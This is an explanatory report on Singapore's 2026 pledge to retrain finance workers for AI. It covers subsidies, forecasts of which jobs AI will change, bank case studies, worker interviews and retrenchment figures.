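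The bank therefore has to identify a job before it gets the money, so this is the package's strongest link between training and employment. IBF's summary includes no minimum period for which the bank must keep the clerk afterwards, though the full terms may. When the support ends, the bank has to pay her whole salary. It will probably use the programme for a clerk it expects to need, and has much less reason to use it if it wants a smaller operations department.

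Another part of the programme supports people who join a new firm. The employer must offer a permanent contract or one of at least a year, in a role that differs substantially from the person's previous work. It can't claim a subsidy for rehiring someone who has just left the company. IBF (2026) also promised staff who need help finding work greater access to career advice through its own service and NTUC's employment institute.

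Firms can also get help with planning. The Straits Times' *Inside Singapore’s AI bootcamp to retrain 35,000 bankers* reported that IBF pays in some cases to map how staff could move into redesigned roles. Firms that work with the Ngee Ann centre may also qualify for a government job redesign grant, which covers up to 70% of the cost for small and medium-sized firms and 50% for larger ones, capped at S$150,000 per firm. That is a small sum for a bank with thousands of staff, but it could pay for most of a project at a small insurer.

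### Free AI tools and the firms' own costs

Temasek Polytechnic lists six months of free access to premium AI tools alongside the changes to training support in the 2026 budget. According to Nanyang Polytechnic's *SkillsFuture AI Subscription*, citizens aged 18 and over qualify if they enrol in selected AI courses that the Skills and Workforce Development Agency funds. Each person can claim one subscription during the three-year programme.

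Many finance staff may not qualify for a personal subscription through their basic training. IBF won't accredit a course that another government agency has already accredited, so the courses that count towards the pledge may not be on the other agency's list. A subscription would also be of limited use at work, since banks restrict the tools staff can use with client data. It could help someone practise at home or prepare to look for another job.

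The budget also changed support for people taking longer courses. Citizens aged 40 and over can get half their average income, up to S$3,000 a month, while they study full-time on an approved course. Since March 2026, those who study part-time on selected courses while working can get S$300 a month. Each person can receive the allowance for up to 24 months in their lifetime. It would help a clerk who leaves banking to train for another profession much more than six months of free software would.

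Firms pay the costs that subsidies don't cover, including the rest of the course fees, the full cost for foreign staff and the wages of everyone who trains during working hours. Firms that run accredited courses under the Standards scheme also pay IBF an annual fee, which reaches S$9,600 when more than 300 people enrol.

Standard Chartered is investing S$4.5 million in AI and data training, according to IBF. The same sum would cover six months of salary support for 100 employees at the maximum rate for people aged 40 and over.

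## Forecasts of which finance jobs AI will change

The Jobs Transformation Map, which firms must use to claim salary support for retraining, is an official forecast of how generative AI could change finance jobs. The consultancy McKinsey researched it for MAS, IBF and Workforce Singapore. McKinsey first examined the tasks that make up each job, which is how most forecasts of AI's effect on work now begin.

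### How a task-based forecast works

Forecasters split a job into tasks and find out how long each one takes. They then judge what share of that time AI could save, either by doing part of the task or by helping a person do it faster. Multiplying the time by the share gives the hours saved on each task, and adding these up gives the total for the job.

The table below is an illustration for an operations clerk who handles payments and trade documents. The tasks resemble those in the map, but the hours and percentages are only examples.

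| Task | Hours a week | Share of time AI saves | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking trade documents for discrepancies | 12 | 50% | 6 |
| Reconciling accounts | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Preparing payments and standard forms | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| Answering queries | 5 | 40% | 2 |
| Resolving unusual cases | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 45% | 18 |

The third column is the weakest part of the calculation because someone has to guess it. If the clerk must reread most of the documents that AI has checked, the saving on that task might be 25% instead of 50%, which would reduce the total saving from 18 hours to 15.

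The answer also depends on what the forecaster means by exposure. AI can speed up four tasks that fill 35 of this clerk's 40 hours. A forecaster who counts all the time spent on those tasks would call 88% of her job exposed, while one who counts only the hours saved would say 45%.

### What the Jobs Transformation Map covers

McKinsey did the research for IBF's *Generative AI Jobs Transformation Map* (2025) between May and September 2024. The report's cover is dated April 2025, but Workforce Singapore's *Jobs Transformation Map* gives October 2025 as the publication date, so the research was about a year old when the report came out. The forecast runs to 2030.

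McKinsey looked at more than 270 job roles in banking, asset management and insurance. It then took a closer look at the more than 130 where it expected generative AI to be most valuable. It left out some smaller parts of the sector, such as financial leasing and securities brokerage.

In the first of four steps, McKinsey started with an American government database of occupations and compared 2,100 work activities with a list of 18 capabilities, such as understanding language. It counted an activity as automatable only once technology was good enough at every capability the activity needs, and asked experts when that would happen. Second, it added the time developers would take to build a working product. Third, it assumed that firms would start using the product when it cost less than the wages of the workers doing the activity.

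The last step is to estimate how fast the product spreads, based on the history of technologies such as personal computers and smartphones. Adoption reaches 50% in about five years in the fastest scenario and about 16 in the slowest. McKinsey used a fast scenario to rate the jobs, which may be too optimistic for some firms. It also surveyed 35 financial institutions in Singapore on how ready they were for generative AI. The average score was 38 out of 100, with retail and corporate banks at 47, private banks at 34 and insurers at 31.

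### How McKinsey classed the jobs

McKinsey rated each role on how much of the work generative AI could automate and on who would use the result. Software engineers use AI-written code in their own work, so they can finish more projects in a year. McKinsey calls this "do more". Investment counsellors help a private bank's client teams with investment ideas. Those teams used to ask the counsellors for product information but can now get it straight from an AI tool. McKinsey classes this role as "do more and do new", meaning that counsellors have time for tasks outside their current line of work.

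The map's appendix lists 78 roles in the first class and 56 in the second. Roles are job titles, so these counts don't show how many people are affected. There are many more bank tellers than heads of legal, but each counts as one role.

Every "head of" role is in the "do more" class, while many of the junior roles below them are in the other. Relationship managers will do more, for example, but their assistants will also need new tasks. The same is true of credit operations managers and their analysts. Tellers and paralegals are among the exceptions, as McKinsey expects them only to do more. But the jobs in which colleagues or customers can most easily bypass the employee and use the AI directly are often the ones where graduates start.

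McKinsey argued that generative AI is more likely to augment jobs than replace them, so neither of its classes is for jobs that will need fewer people. Both are based on what an employee could do with the time AI saves, assuming the firm keeps her. IBF calls the study "one possible view" and warns that the outcome depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and how the technology develops.

Generative AI could add S$330 billion to S$550 billion a year to the global financial sector, or 2.8% to 4.7% of its revenue. McKinsey estimated that in Singapore, about 80% of generative AI's value to firms would come from sales and marketing, customer operations, risk management, and engineering and technology.

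McKinsey calculated the Singapore value by multiplying the number of workers by their wages and by the extra share of their work that generative AI could automate. If a bank has 100 clerks on S$60,000 a year and AI can take over another 20% of their work, the value would be S$1.2 million. The bank could gain this by giving the clerks other work worth S$1.2 million, or by employing 20 fewer clerks. The estimate is the same in both cases, so a large potential gain in customer operations could mean either different work or fewer jobs for the people there.

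### Skills and moves to other jobs

McKinsey sorted staff into four training groups by how they would work with AI. Business leaders decide where to use it, and technology practitioners build and run the systems. Risk and compliance practitioners set the rules and check that the firm follows them. Business users, such as relationship managers and product analysts, use the tools in their daily work.

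All four groups need to understand the principles of generative AI and how to write prompts. Business users also need to know how to use it responsibly, and these skills make up the basic training in the 2026 pledge. The other groups need more specialised skills. For example, technology staff need to know how to choose and test models, and risk staff need to understand data governance. The grouping is sensible for planning courses but is little help in judging job security. A relationship manager and a credit operations analyst need the same basic skills, although McKinsey expects AI to change the analyst's job more.

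The map also suggests two possible moves for people in "do more and do new" roles. McKinsey scored each pair of jobs from 0 to 1 by how much their skills overlap. A credit operations analyst could take on work from transaction banking operations (0.58) or customer due diligence (0.55), which involves checking who a bank's clients are. But analysts in both of those areas are also in the "do more and do new" class, so after retraining, she could find AI changing her new job just as much as her old one.

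Some people have no closely matching job to move into. The best suggestion for an execution trader, who carries out clients' trades, is product marketing, with an overlap score of 0.20. McKinsey warned that retraining is unlikely to succeed when the overlap is low.

Several of its examples also move people towards the same work. Investment counsellors and assistant relationship managers could both spend the time they save on client relationships. Staff who design products could look for new clients, which McKinsey noted would reduce the need to hire for front-office jobs. Each move makes sense for the individual, but they can all work only if the bank has enough clients for everyone.

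### Other estimates for Singapore

The International Monetary Fund's estimate is higher than most. Its paper *Impact of AI on Singapore's Labor Market* (Khan, 2024) found that about 77% of employed residents were in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 60% of workers in advanced economies generally. Khan used the 2022 labour force survey, which covers the whole economy and leaves out non-resident workers.

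Khan's exposure scores came from earlier research based on human abilities, such as understanding speech, instead of tasks. The researchers asked online gig workers which of 52 abilities were related to ten uses of AI, then weighted the abilities by their importance in each occupation. Khan called an occupation highly exposed if its score was above the median for all occupations. His 77% is therefore the share of Singapore's workers who are in the more exposed half of occupations, not the share of their work that AI could do.

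Khan also used a second score, for complementarity, to estimate whether AI would help these workers or compete with them. The score is higher in jobs where mistakes are serious, a person has to make the final decision or the work takes long training. The exposed workers split almost evenly, with 38.9% of all employed residents in jobs where AI is more likely to help and 38.6% in jobs where it is more likely to replace labour. Managers were in the first group, while clerical workers and business and administration professionals, who include many people in bank operations, were in the second. About 49% of women were in the second group, against 29% of men, partly because more women do clerical work.

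Khan and McKinsey agree that AI will change a great deal of office work, but they differ on technology staff. Khan put information technology professionals among those at greater risk, while McKinsey expected software engineers to do more of their existing work. Their forecasts differ partly because only Khan had a category for workers whom AI might replace.

In 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, found that 42.2% of employment in Singapore had more than minimal exposure to generative AI, according to Eco-Business' *Women, young workers to be hardest hit by AI disruption in Asean*. This was the highest share in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. Across the region, the share was 22.9%, and only 3.3% of employment was in the most exposed occupations, according to the ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026). The ILO looked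 only at generative AI and used a different cut-off from Khan's, so the gap between 42% and 77% doesn't mean that exposure fell.

An index from Singapore Management University (SMU) is the most promising of these measures for tracking change. SMU researchers score the tasks in real jobs by whether current AI can perform them, then combine the scores for each occupation. SMU's *Measuring AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that higher-skilled white-collar jobs are the most exposed. The index has monthly job data going back to 2012, so it can also show whether employers are advertising fewer exposed jobs. The university and SkillsFuture Singapore are discussing how to use the findings.

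### From exposure to headcount

An exposure score covers only the hours a job takes, but the number of jobs also depends on how much work there is. If a bank has 20 clerks like the one in the table and AI saves 45% of their time, 11 clerks can do the same work. To keep all 20 busy, the bank would need about 82% more work of the same kind, or enough other work to fill the time.

*Measuring Firm-Level Artificial Intelligence Use and Its Effects on Firm Performance*, a study Singapore's trade ministry published in August 2026, describes three ways this extra work might arise. When AI takes over some tasks, staff can move to others that need judgement or contact with clients. AI can also help a firm create new products. Finally, it can cut costs, so the firm can lower its prices and sell more. If sales rise enough, the firm may hire people even though it needs less labour for each sale.

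The study compared firms that had advertised AI-related jobs with similar firms that had not, using data up to 2024. A year after first advertising such a job, firms across the economy employed 8% more people than they otherwise would have. In finance and insurance, revenue, profit and average local wages rose. The study reports significant employment gains in wholesale trade and in information and communications, but not in finance and insurance. It suggests that finance firms may have shifted towards better-paid staff. A bank that hired data scientists and let its operations department shrink would fit this pattern.

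These results are a reason not to infer job losses from exposure scores alone, since finance is highly exposed and showed no significant fall in employment either. But firms that were about to grow may have been more likely to hire AI specialists, and the comparison can't completely rule this out. The method also misses firms that bought AI tools without hiring specialists, and the data end before AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own, came into wide use.

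An earlier official forecast gives another reason for caution. Ernst & Young's 2019 study of data analytics and automation for MAS and IBF forecast that 40 finance roles would lose much of their work to technology within a few years (Finextra, *Automation could displace 40 FS industry job roles*). Finance employment kept growing. Some of those roles may still have shrunk while banks hired for others, so the forecast could have been right about the roles but of little use for predicting total employment.

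### Relationship managers and their clients

The clearest case for growth is private banking. In a Bloomberg article that The Straits Times carried, Mohan Jayaraman, a senior partner at the consultancy Bain, said AI could allow a relationship manager to look after 60 or 70 clients instead of 50. For a bank with 3,000 clients, the arithmetic is simple:

| Clients per manager | Managers needed for 3,000 clients | Clients needed to keep 60 managers |
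|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 3,000 |
| 60 | 50 | 3,600 (20% more) |
| 70 | 43 | 4,200 (40% more) |

The official argument is that firms will attract more clients. In *Institute of Banking and Finance Distinction Evening*, Chee (2025) said AI would make firms more competitive, and hoped they would then expand in Singapore and create more jobs. He also said firms were still keen to hire in wealth management, financial advice and compliance.

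Figures for the number of wealthy clients would be the best test, but growth in the sector gives a rough idea. Goh (2026) reported in *Singapore's financial sector grew 4.3% in 2025* that the sector grew by an average of 4.6% a year from 2021 to 2025. If client numbers grew at that rate, the bank would take about four years to add 20% and seven and a half to add 40%. Assets under management rose faster, by 10.1% in the latest annual figures. At that rate, the bank would take about two years to add 20% and three and a half to add 40%. But assets also rise when share prices go up or existing clients get richer, so asset growth probably overstates the growth in clients.

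Much depends on how quickly managers can take on more clients. Suppose it takes two years:

| Annual growth in clients | Managers needed at 60 clients each | Managers needed at 70 clients each |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 55 | 47 |
| 10.1% | 61 | 52 |

The bank keeps all 60 managers only if clients grow quickly and AI brings the smaller of Jayaraman's two gains. In the other three cases, it needs 5 to 13 fewer managers.

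The bank may not have to dismiss anyone. If one manager in ten leaves each year and the bank hires no replacements, the number of managers would fall from 60 to about 49 after two years. Walter Theseira, an economist at the Singapore University of Social Sciences, told Bloomberg that many banks were already choosing not to replace people who moved on. The managers who stay would keep their jobs, but there would be fewer openings for their assistants.

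AI could also bring in clients whom private banks have found too expensive to serve, such as McKinsey's example of people with S$500,000 to S$2 million in financial assets. This is a good argument for growth but a weaker one for jobs, because the bank can afford to serve these clients only if each takes less of a manager's time. When managers handle 60 clients each, the bank has ten more managers than it needs. If a manager could look after 120 of the new clients, the bank would need 1,200 of them to keep those ten managers busy, twice as many as in the first table.

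Competition also limits the gain. Banks in other financial centres can buy similar AI tools, so Singapore may have to improve just to keep its clients. Growth in wealth management helps operations staff much less. A bank with 20% more private clients would have more payments and forms to process, but the increase would be far below the 82% needed to keep the 20 clerks busy.

By August 2026, at least one minister, Tan See Leng, was warning that AI could let companies produce more with fewer workers, so Singapore could not assume that growth would create as many jobs as before, Marketing-Interactive reported. He was speaking about the whole economy, but finance is one of the sectors where this seems most likely.

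### How the ratings have aged

When McKinsey did its research in 2024, generative AI was mostly a tool for producing drafts. It could summarise a long document, answer routine questions or suggest code, and a person usually decided what to do next. The map's introduction describes agents and better reasoning as coming soon. According to its preface, which was written later, newer models had appeared since the study ended.

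As of late 2026, AI agents can plan and carry out long pieces of work, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Banks also use agents, for example to draft documents for relationship managers at Bank of Singapore.

This affects both of the questions McKinsey used to classify jobs. More of the work can now be automated, and the change can be sudden. Under McKinsey's rule, an activity that needs five capabilities stays with a person as long as AI is too weak at one of them. When AI improves enough at that one, the whole activity becomes automatable, along with any others held back only by the same weakness.

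Agents also change who uses AI's output. McKinsey put software engineers in the "do more" class because they would use AI's code themselves. If a bank's marketing department can get a small working program from an agent, it no longer needs to go through an engineer. By McKinsey's test, part of the engineer's job then belongs in the "do more and do new" class. The same could happen to relationship managers if clients start taking routine questions to an AI adviser.

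The clerk in the first table would also be affected. If an agent could handle half of her unusual cases, AI would save 20.5 hours of her week instead of 18, and the bank would need 10 clerks instead of 11 to do the work of 20. The difference is small because unusual cases take up little of her week. But training schemes tend to offer clerks those cases when AI takes over the routine payments.

Banks don't necessarily adopt AI as fast as it improves, because they still have to connect it to old computer systems, control the risks and persuade staff to use it. McKinsey had also already assumed fairly fast adoption. The map's ratings are therefore more likely to underestimate what AI can do than how far banks will have adopted it by 2030.

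IBF could address this by re-rating the jobs every year, starting with junior roles and those it suggests people move into. Until it does, the government may pay up to 90% of a clerk's salary while she retrains for a role that now looks less safe than it did in 2024.

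## Reports from inside the banks

Before the 23 firms made their pledge, MAS and IBF tested AI training with a smaller group. In October 2025 Chee said ten financial institutions had joined pilots to work out how AI would change particular jobs and how to support the people who did them. By December there were 11. IBF lists them as Citibank, DBS, Franklin Templeton, HSBC, Income Insurance, Manulife, OCBC, Prudential, Standard Chartered, UBS and UOB. Four of these (DBS, OCBC, UOB and UBS) are among the eight pledge signatories the press has named.

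Chee concluded from the pilots that every employee needs basic AI skills, and that people whose jobs are changing need further training as their firm brings in new tools. Both ideas went into the pledge a year later. They are sensible, but Chee reached them early. Bank of Singapore had launched the AI tool he praised only four months before, in June 2025, according to OCBC's *Private Banking*. It was too soon to know whether its users would earn more, win promotion or keep their jobs.

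### How firms become examples

Firms and officials choose the cases that appear in speeches and press releases. IBF's website features employees from DBS, UOB and Standard Chartered who are all doing well in jobs that use AI. Someone who trained and then failed to find a new role is unlikely to appear there.

All five winners of IBF's Inspire Award in 2025 (DBS, HSBC, Manulife, OCBC and UOB) were pilot firms, and DBS won a second award for workforce transformation. Firms apply for the Inspire Award themselves. Under IBF's 2026 rules, taking part in the AI pilots and serving on IBF's committees both count in a firm's favour. IBF's chief executive and a member of its council judge the entries.

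Applicants must state how many staff attended IBF-recognised courses, how much the firm spends on training per employee and how many people it has reskilled. They can describe other outcomes in their own words, but IBF doesn't ask how many retrained staff got a pay rise or still worked at the firm a year later. An award is therefore good evidence that a firm trained many people and worked closely with IBF, but much weaker evidence that the training improved those people's careers.

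If one bank turns a payments clerk into a fraud investigator, other banks learn that the job can be redesigned, even if the case was hand-picked. To find out how often this works, they would need to know how many clerks started the training and how similar clerks fared without it. If 60 out of 100 retrained clerks move to better jobs within a year, but 50 out of 100 similar clerks do so without the training, it helped about ten of those 60.

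### Source-of-wealth reports at Bank of Singapore

The most detailed case comes from Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private bank. Before a private bank accepts a wealthy client, it has to establish that the client's money came from a legitimate source. According to Bank of Singapore (2025), relationship managers used to read hundreds of pages of financial statements, tax notices, property valuations and payslips, then write a report. Some managers were more experienced than others, and reports could contain gaps or inconsistencies.

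Managers still collect the documents, but they now upload them to an AI tool that writes the draft. The tool also compares the client's statements with benchmarks such as salaries and company revenues. This should catch, for example, a client's claim to have saved S$20 million from a job that usually pays S$150,000 a year. The manager checks and edits the draft before the bank's internal reviewers assess it. Ruth Yeo, a relationship manager, said she used to spend days sifting through emails and documents and now only has to verify the details and refine the text.

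Published accounts of the time saved differ. Bank of Singapore said the time needed had fallen from 10 days to one hour. OCBC (2026) called the 10 days an average, but OCBC's *Operations and Technology* gives "up to" 10 days, which would make it the maximum. According to the Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, the team's AI models could do in 10 minutes what used to take a private banker an entire day.

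The difference matters for jobs. If a manager writes 12 of these reports a year and each one took ten full working days, the tool would save her about 950 hours, or nearly half her working year. If each took one day, it would save about 94 hours, or 12 working days. The 10 days probably include time the manager spent waiting or doing other work, so the true saving is likely to be well below half a year. The 10 minutes may be the models' running time, with the rest of the hour for the manager's checks.

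An hour is also too short to read the whole file. At two minutes a page, 300 pages would take ten hours, so the manager has to rely on the tool for most of the reading and choose which details to verify. Kelvin Chiang, whose team built the AI models, explained to MAS before the launch how staff would react if the system made something up. The bank has published much more about the tool than about how managers learned to check its output.

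Writing the report is only one step in taking on a client. In July 2026 OCBC launched a wider AI platform that does much of the background checking before a manager approaches a prospective client. With it, the bank can open an account in 15 business days if the client sends the documents promptly, compared with an industry median of about six weeks. OCBC said simple cases could eventually take a day. Much of the remaining time goes on tasks such as obtaining documents and reviewing the case, which faster drafting doesn't shorten.

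The platform also suggests promising new clients to relationship managers, using information that the compliance department has gathered. Bank of Singapore's chief executive, Jason Moo, expected this to help attract bankers. The bank wants to be among Asia's top five private banks within three to five years, so it seems to plan to use the time it saves to grow, at least among relationship managers.

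### Underwriters at Manulife and AI governance staff at Prudential

Manulife is redesigning the job of its retail underwriters, who decide whether to insure a person and at what price. Goh (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SPS Goh Hanyan*, said that the underwriters would learn to use AI tools to analyse risk, then take on more complex cases and wealthier customers. A complex case might be a business owner with a heart condition and companies in three countries who wants S$20 million of cover, rather than a healthy 30-year-old who wants a modest life policy.

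The underwriters are retraining through IBF's Career Conversion Programme, so Manulife must have a redesigned role planned for them. Chee expected the change to increase revenue and hoped it would speed up the underwriters' careers. Two months later, Goh, a government parliamentary secretary, still described the benefits in the future tense. Neither said how many underwriters were involved.

There are fewer wealthy business owners than ordinary applicants, so Manulife needs to attract more such owners for all its underwriters to move up to complex cases. In 2025 it began training its financial consultants in estate planning so that they could serve richer clients, according to IBF's award citation. If the consultants sell more large policies, the underwriters will have more complex cases to assess.

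Goh, a Manulife executive, said at a launch event that demand for AI courses inside the company had been high, (Re)in Asia reported. Goh also said that the Singapore office had used about 200,000 prompts, without giving the period. The count shows that people are trying the tools, but it doesn't measure how well they use them, since someone who rewrites a poor prompt five times adds more to it than someone who gets a good answer at once.

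Prudential has a smaller plan, for its 11 compliance and technology security staff. Chee named AI governance as a field where demand may grow. This work can involve testing an AI system for errors before a firm uses it, deciding who is responsible for it and checking that it still works properly a year later.

The 11 employees are well placed to make the change because they already assess risks and apply rules. McKinsey warns that retraining rarely works when two jobs share few skills, which would be a problem for many payments clerks but isn't for these employees. A firm also needs far fewer people to govern its AI systems than to process claims by hand, so AI governance is unlikely to provide enough jobs for the staff of a large operations department.

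### Customer service at DBS

DBS built an AI assistant for the staff who answer customers' calls and messages, and introduced it in Singapore in 2024. Computer Weekly's *CW Innovation Awards* reports that these staff previously searched for product information, wrote call summaries from memory and recordings, and had to handle large numbers of written messages on time. The assistant transcribes calls as they happen and finds relevant information in the bank's records. It also sorts messages by urgency and drafts replies.

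DBS planned refresher training for all its customer service officers before the launch. It then monitored performance daily to make sure they used the tool as intended, and offered incentives to use it. This probably got officers to adopt the tool faster than a course alone would have. It could also discourage them from ignoring poor suggestions, depending on how managers use the performance figures.

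DBS's customer service assistant has cut call handling time by up to 20%. Tearsheet put the bank's customer service workforce in Singapore at 500. If every call became 20% shorter and the number of calls stayed the same, 400 officers could do the work of 500, but the real saving is smaller because 20% is the maximum. DBS has said it will not lay off permanent staff, though it plans to cut about 4,000 contract and temporary roles.

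In DBS's *I went from answering calls to testing AI* (2026), Shafira Nurmuzaliffah recalls joining the call centre for what she thought would be a gap year. Six years later, after mentoring new staff, she is a generative AI evaluator. Her experience on the phones helps her judge whether the assistant's answers would be useful to a call centre officer. She is also helping to train a voice bot that will talk to customers directly and, if it works well, may reduce the number of call centre officers DBS needs.

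DBS (2019) had earlier reported retraining more than 500 call centre staff for 13 new roles, including voice biometrics specialists and live chat agents. This is better evidence than a single success story because it shows that the bank could retrain hundreds of people. But the assistant now drafts replies to written messages, so some of the new chat agents may have had to change how they work again within a few years.

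### Redesigned jobs elsewhere at DBS

DBS also runs projects that change whole departments at once. Tan Su Shan writes in *CEO reflections* that in each one the bank reorganises work between people and AI, retrains staff and simplifies the organisation's structure. DBS finished nine in 2025, against a target of six, and Tan See Leng counted 12 by August 2026.

One of the 12 involved assistants to private bankers, a job that McKinsey had expected AI to change a great deal. DBS turned the job into a role called client enablement partner. AI does the routine tasks, while the employee deals with clients, coordinates complicated requests and looks for new business. The minister named one person who had made the change, Angelina Wong. Her case shows that an assistant can take on this work. To judge the effect on jobs, one would need to know how many assistants the bank had before and how many partners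 it has now.

In corporate lending, DBS uses as many as 70 AI agents to draft a credit report, which assesses whether a company is creditworthy and how much the bank should lend it. The agents read market reports and analyse the company's accounts. A credit manager then reviews the draft and makes the final decision. According to DBS's *CEO Tan Shu Shan on how agentic AI is transforming the bank*, relationship managers can use the time saved to see existing clients more often and look for new ones.

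Human Resources Online's *DBS & IBF sign MOU to build AI skills across the bank* (2026) reports that DBS had already taught basic AI skills to all 40,000 of its staff worldwide, including 14,800 in Singapore. But at the signing of that agreement, Tan See Leng spoke of the 14,800 as people who would gain the skills through it. Perhaps they had taken the bank's own courses, some of which IBF had yet to recognise.

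DBS's figure for staff in the jobs that AI is changing most has also varied. IBF's citation for the 2025 award said the bank had selected more than 12,000 employees for further training and that nearly all had started. DBS's annual report for 2025 put the number selected at over 11,000. By August 2026 the bank described more than 11,000 people as trained. They may all have finished their courses by then, but finishing a course doesn't necessarily mean someone has moved into a new role.

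Basic training doesn't guarantee that people will use AI much, either. FCC Singapore's *DBS says AI push is paying off*, a reprint of a Business Times article, reports that more than 60% of DBS's staff were "very actively" using its internal chatbot in February 2026. Tan Su Shan admitted that the chatbot had been "not so good" when the bank introduced it but said it had since improved. Staff had good reason to adopt it slowly, and more lessons in writing prompts would not have fixed a weak tool.

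### Retraining at UOB and OCBC

By late 2025, nine in ten UOB employees had completed basic training in generative AI, according to IBF. The bank had given all its staff access to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and had more than 300 uses for AI. UOB (2025) said it would redesign the jobs that technology affected most, with the help of IBF and Workforce Singapore.

UOB's 12-month programme for moving staff into new roles, Better U Pivot, follows a "place and train" approach. The bank gives the employee the new role first, then trains her for it and coaches both her and her new manager. This removes one of the main risks of retraining, that someone spends months learning and then finds no vacancy. It also means the programme can help only as many people as the bank has roles to fill.

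UOB piloted the programme in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared. The bank said the early participants were now working successfully in their new roles. It would be useful to know how many dropped out and whether the others earn more than before.

UOB wrote in *Building and Deepening Long-term Relationships* that success "is not measured by headcount savings alone", which suggests that it does count those savings as one measure. The bank also wants staff to be more capable, more engaged and more employable over the long term. A bank can pursue all these aims by training most of its staff well and employing fewer people.

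OCBC uses AI in many ordinary jobs. One tool summarises calls for contact centre staff, another answers employees' questions about internal policies, and others have reduced engineers' coding and testing effort by 20 to 30%. AI models also filter out false alarms in money-laundering checks, which used to take up much of compliance officers' time. OCBC maps out how staff can move into related roles, according to The Straits Times' report on the pledge.

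### The few results that firms have measured

OCBC has published one of the few comparisons of trained and untrained employees. In 2026 its consumer bank began a six-month programme that uses generative AI to coach wealth advisers on investments, products and dealing with customers. Within three months, the advisers were making twice as many weekly appointments as colleagues who had not yet completed the programme. Their revenue was 50% higher than in the previous three months.

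These results are promising, but they may overstate the effect. If OCBC enrolled its keenest advisers first, they might have made more appointments anyway. The revenue figure compares the advisers with their own earlier results, so a good quarter for the stock market could explain part of the gain. The programme uses AI to teach people to advise and sell, so it offers little evidence about the pledge's basic course, which teaches people to use AI.

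DBS compared customers who were offered AI-driven services with a control group who were not, and estimated that AI brought in S$1 billion of economic value in 2025. The bank could also use a control group to study retraining in the Co-Lab. So far, Tan Su Shan has said only that DBS will look to track the productivity and capacity it gains from redesigning departments.

### What workers say

Employees who appear in their own firm's publications are enthusiastic about AI. Three people who spoke to Bloomberg were more ambivalent. Two of them withheld their full names because they were discussing their work or their employer. Three interviews can't show what most finance workers think, but these three people described some problems that rarely appear in press releases.

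David, 39, manages money for a bank's wealthy clients. Preparing a customer's order form used to take him about an hour and now takes 10 to 12 minutes. He works faster than at any time in his 16-year career and has more time for clients. But his bosses now expect more of him, and he feels unsettled.

David's account supports the banks' claim that the tools save time. If he prepares four forms a day, he gains more than three hours. The worry is that his bank can ask him to fill those hours with more client meetings, and that the higher output eventually becomes the standard. Mohan Jayaraman of Bain argued that relationship managers can also earn more when they cover more clients, but that depends on how the bank sets their bonuses. David mentioned higher expectations but no higher pay.

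Woon Leng, who is in her sixties, manages a branch of a local bank where she has worked for more than 40 years. She uses ChatGPT to help answer customers' questions about products. Her branch is too busy for training during the day, so staff take online AI courses after work and then try to pass a test. She feels the training adds to an already demanding job.

Even a short course is a burden for someone who has to do it in the evening. The larger subsidies for older citizens don't give Woon Leng any more time. Her bank could solve much of the problem by sending someone to cover the branch for an afternoon. Otherwise, the pledge could mean unpaid extra work for some of the people it is supposed to help.

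Vania Lim, 22, spent a summer as an AI intern in HSBC's payments team. She is optimistic about new jobs in areas such as digital assets, but worries that some junior recruits' skills no longer stand out. Everyone she meets knows how to use AI, she said, so it is "no longer so much of a competitive advantage".

Her point also applies to the pledge. A certificate in basic AI skills may help an applicant when few others have one. Once 80,000 people at the largest firms have had the same training, employers will expect it. Those without it will be at a disadvantage, but it won't help a manager decide which of two trained employees to promote.

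### Judgement and communication

Several employers have said AI training is only a start. UOB's Dean Tong said the bank's next phase included strengthening judgement, critical thinking, communication and leadership. Lee Yan Hong, head of human resources at DBS, wants staff to use the time AI saves for critical thinking, solving problems and building relationships.

Gan (2026), in *DPM Gan Kim Yong at the "Trust and AI" Leaders Dialogue*, said he expected the most useful people to combine AI skills with expertise in a field such as compliance, insurance or wealth management. He also told finance leaders to ask what new roles they could create, as well as how much money AI could save them.

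The source-of-wealth reports show why this combination matters. An AI draft may state that a client made his fortune by selling a family business, and the documents may match. An experienced relationship manager may still notice that the price was far too high for a business of that kind, or that the buyer was a relative. She then has to ask the client about it without offending him. A course on writing prompts does not teach the knowledge of business sales or the people skills she needs for this.

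These abilities take much longer to teach than basic AI skills. UOB's 12 months of coaching and OCBC's six-month programme for wealth advisers are closer to what is needed than a short online course. But judgement is harder to test than knowledge of AI principles.

Lee has described DBS's philosophy as "save people, not jobs", according to finews.asia's *DBS Reskills 11,000 Staff as AI Reshapes Banking Jobs*. For example, DBS might move a call centre officer into a new role, perhaps with better career prospects, and then close her old post.

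Jochen Wirtz, a marketing professor at the National University of Singapore, thought banks would do better to freeze hiring and retrain the staff they have. He told Bloomberg that it would be foolish to hire large numbers of people now and have to let them go in three or four years.

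## Employment figures and employer surveys

Retrenchments in Singapore rose for five quarters in a row up to September 2026, and the Ministry of Manpower has repeatedly named finance as one of the sectors behind the increase. Nearly all the figures predate the pledge, so they can't measure its effect. They show what the job market was like when the 23 firms made the pledge.

### Retrenchments since mid-2025

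| Quarter | All sectors | Finance and insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 3,670 | 730 |
| Q4 2025 | 3,690 | 540 |
| Q1 2026 | 3,830 | 610 |
| Q2 2026 | 4,620 | – |
| Q3 2026 (preliminary) | 4,800 | – |

The finance counts come from the Ministry of Manpower's *Labour Market Report First Quarter 2026* (2026). The Straits Times reported that finance was again among the sectors driving the increase in the second quarter (*Singapore labour market expands in Q2 even as retrenchments rise*, 2026) and that retrenchments in finance stayed high in the third (*Retrenchments in Singapore inch up in Q3 2026*, 2026). Neither article gave a count for finance. The ministry's full third-quarter report is due in mid-December 2026.

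Total retrenchments in Singapore rose by 31% over the year, mostly in the second quarter of 2026. They are now at their highest since late 2020 but still well below recession levels. Quarterly retrenchments ranged from 5,980 to 12,760 in the 2009 financial crisis and from 5,640 to 9,120 in the pandemic, according to CNA's *Singapore retrenchments hit highest level in over five years in Q2* (2026).

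Quarterly figures for finance fluctuate a lot, so annual ones are a better guide. Finance and insurance firms retrenched 1,820 people in 2023, 1,880 in 2024 and 2,360 in 2025, a 30% increase in two years. The total for all sectors barely changed over that period and started to climb only later.

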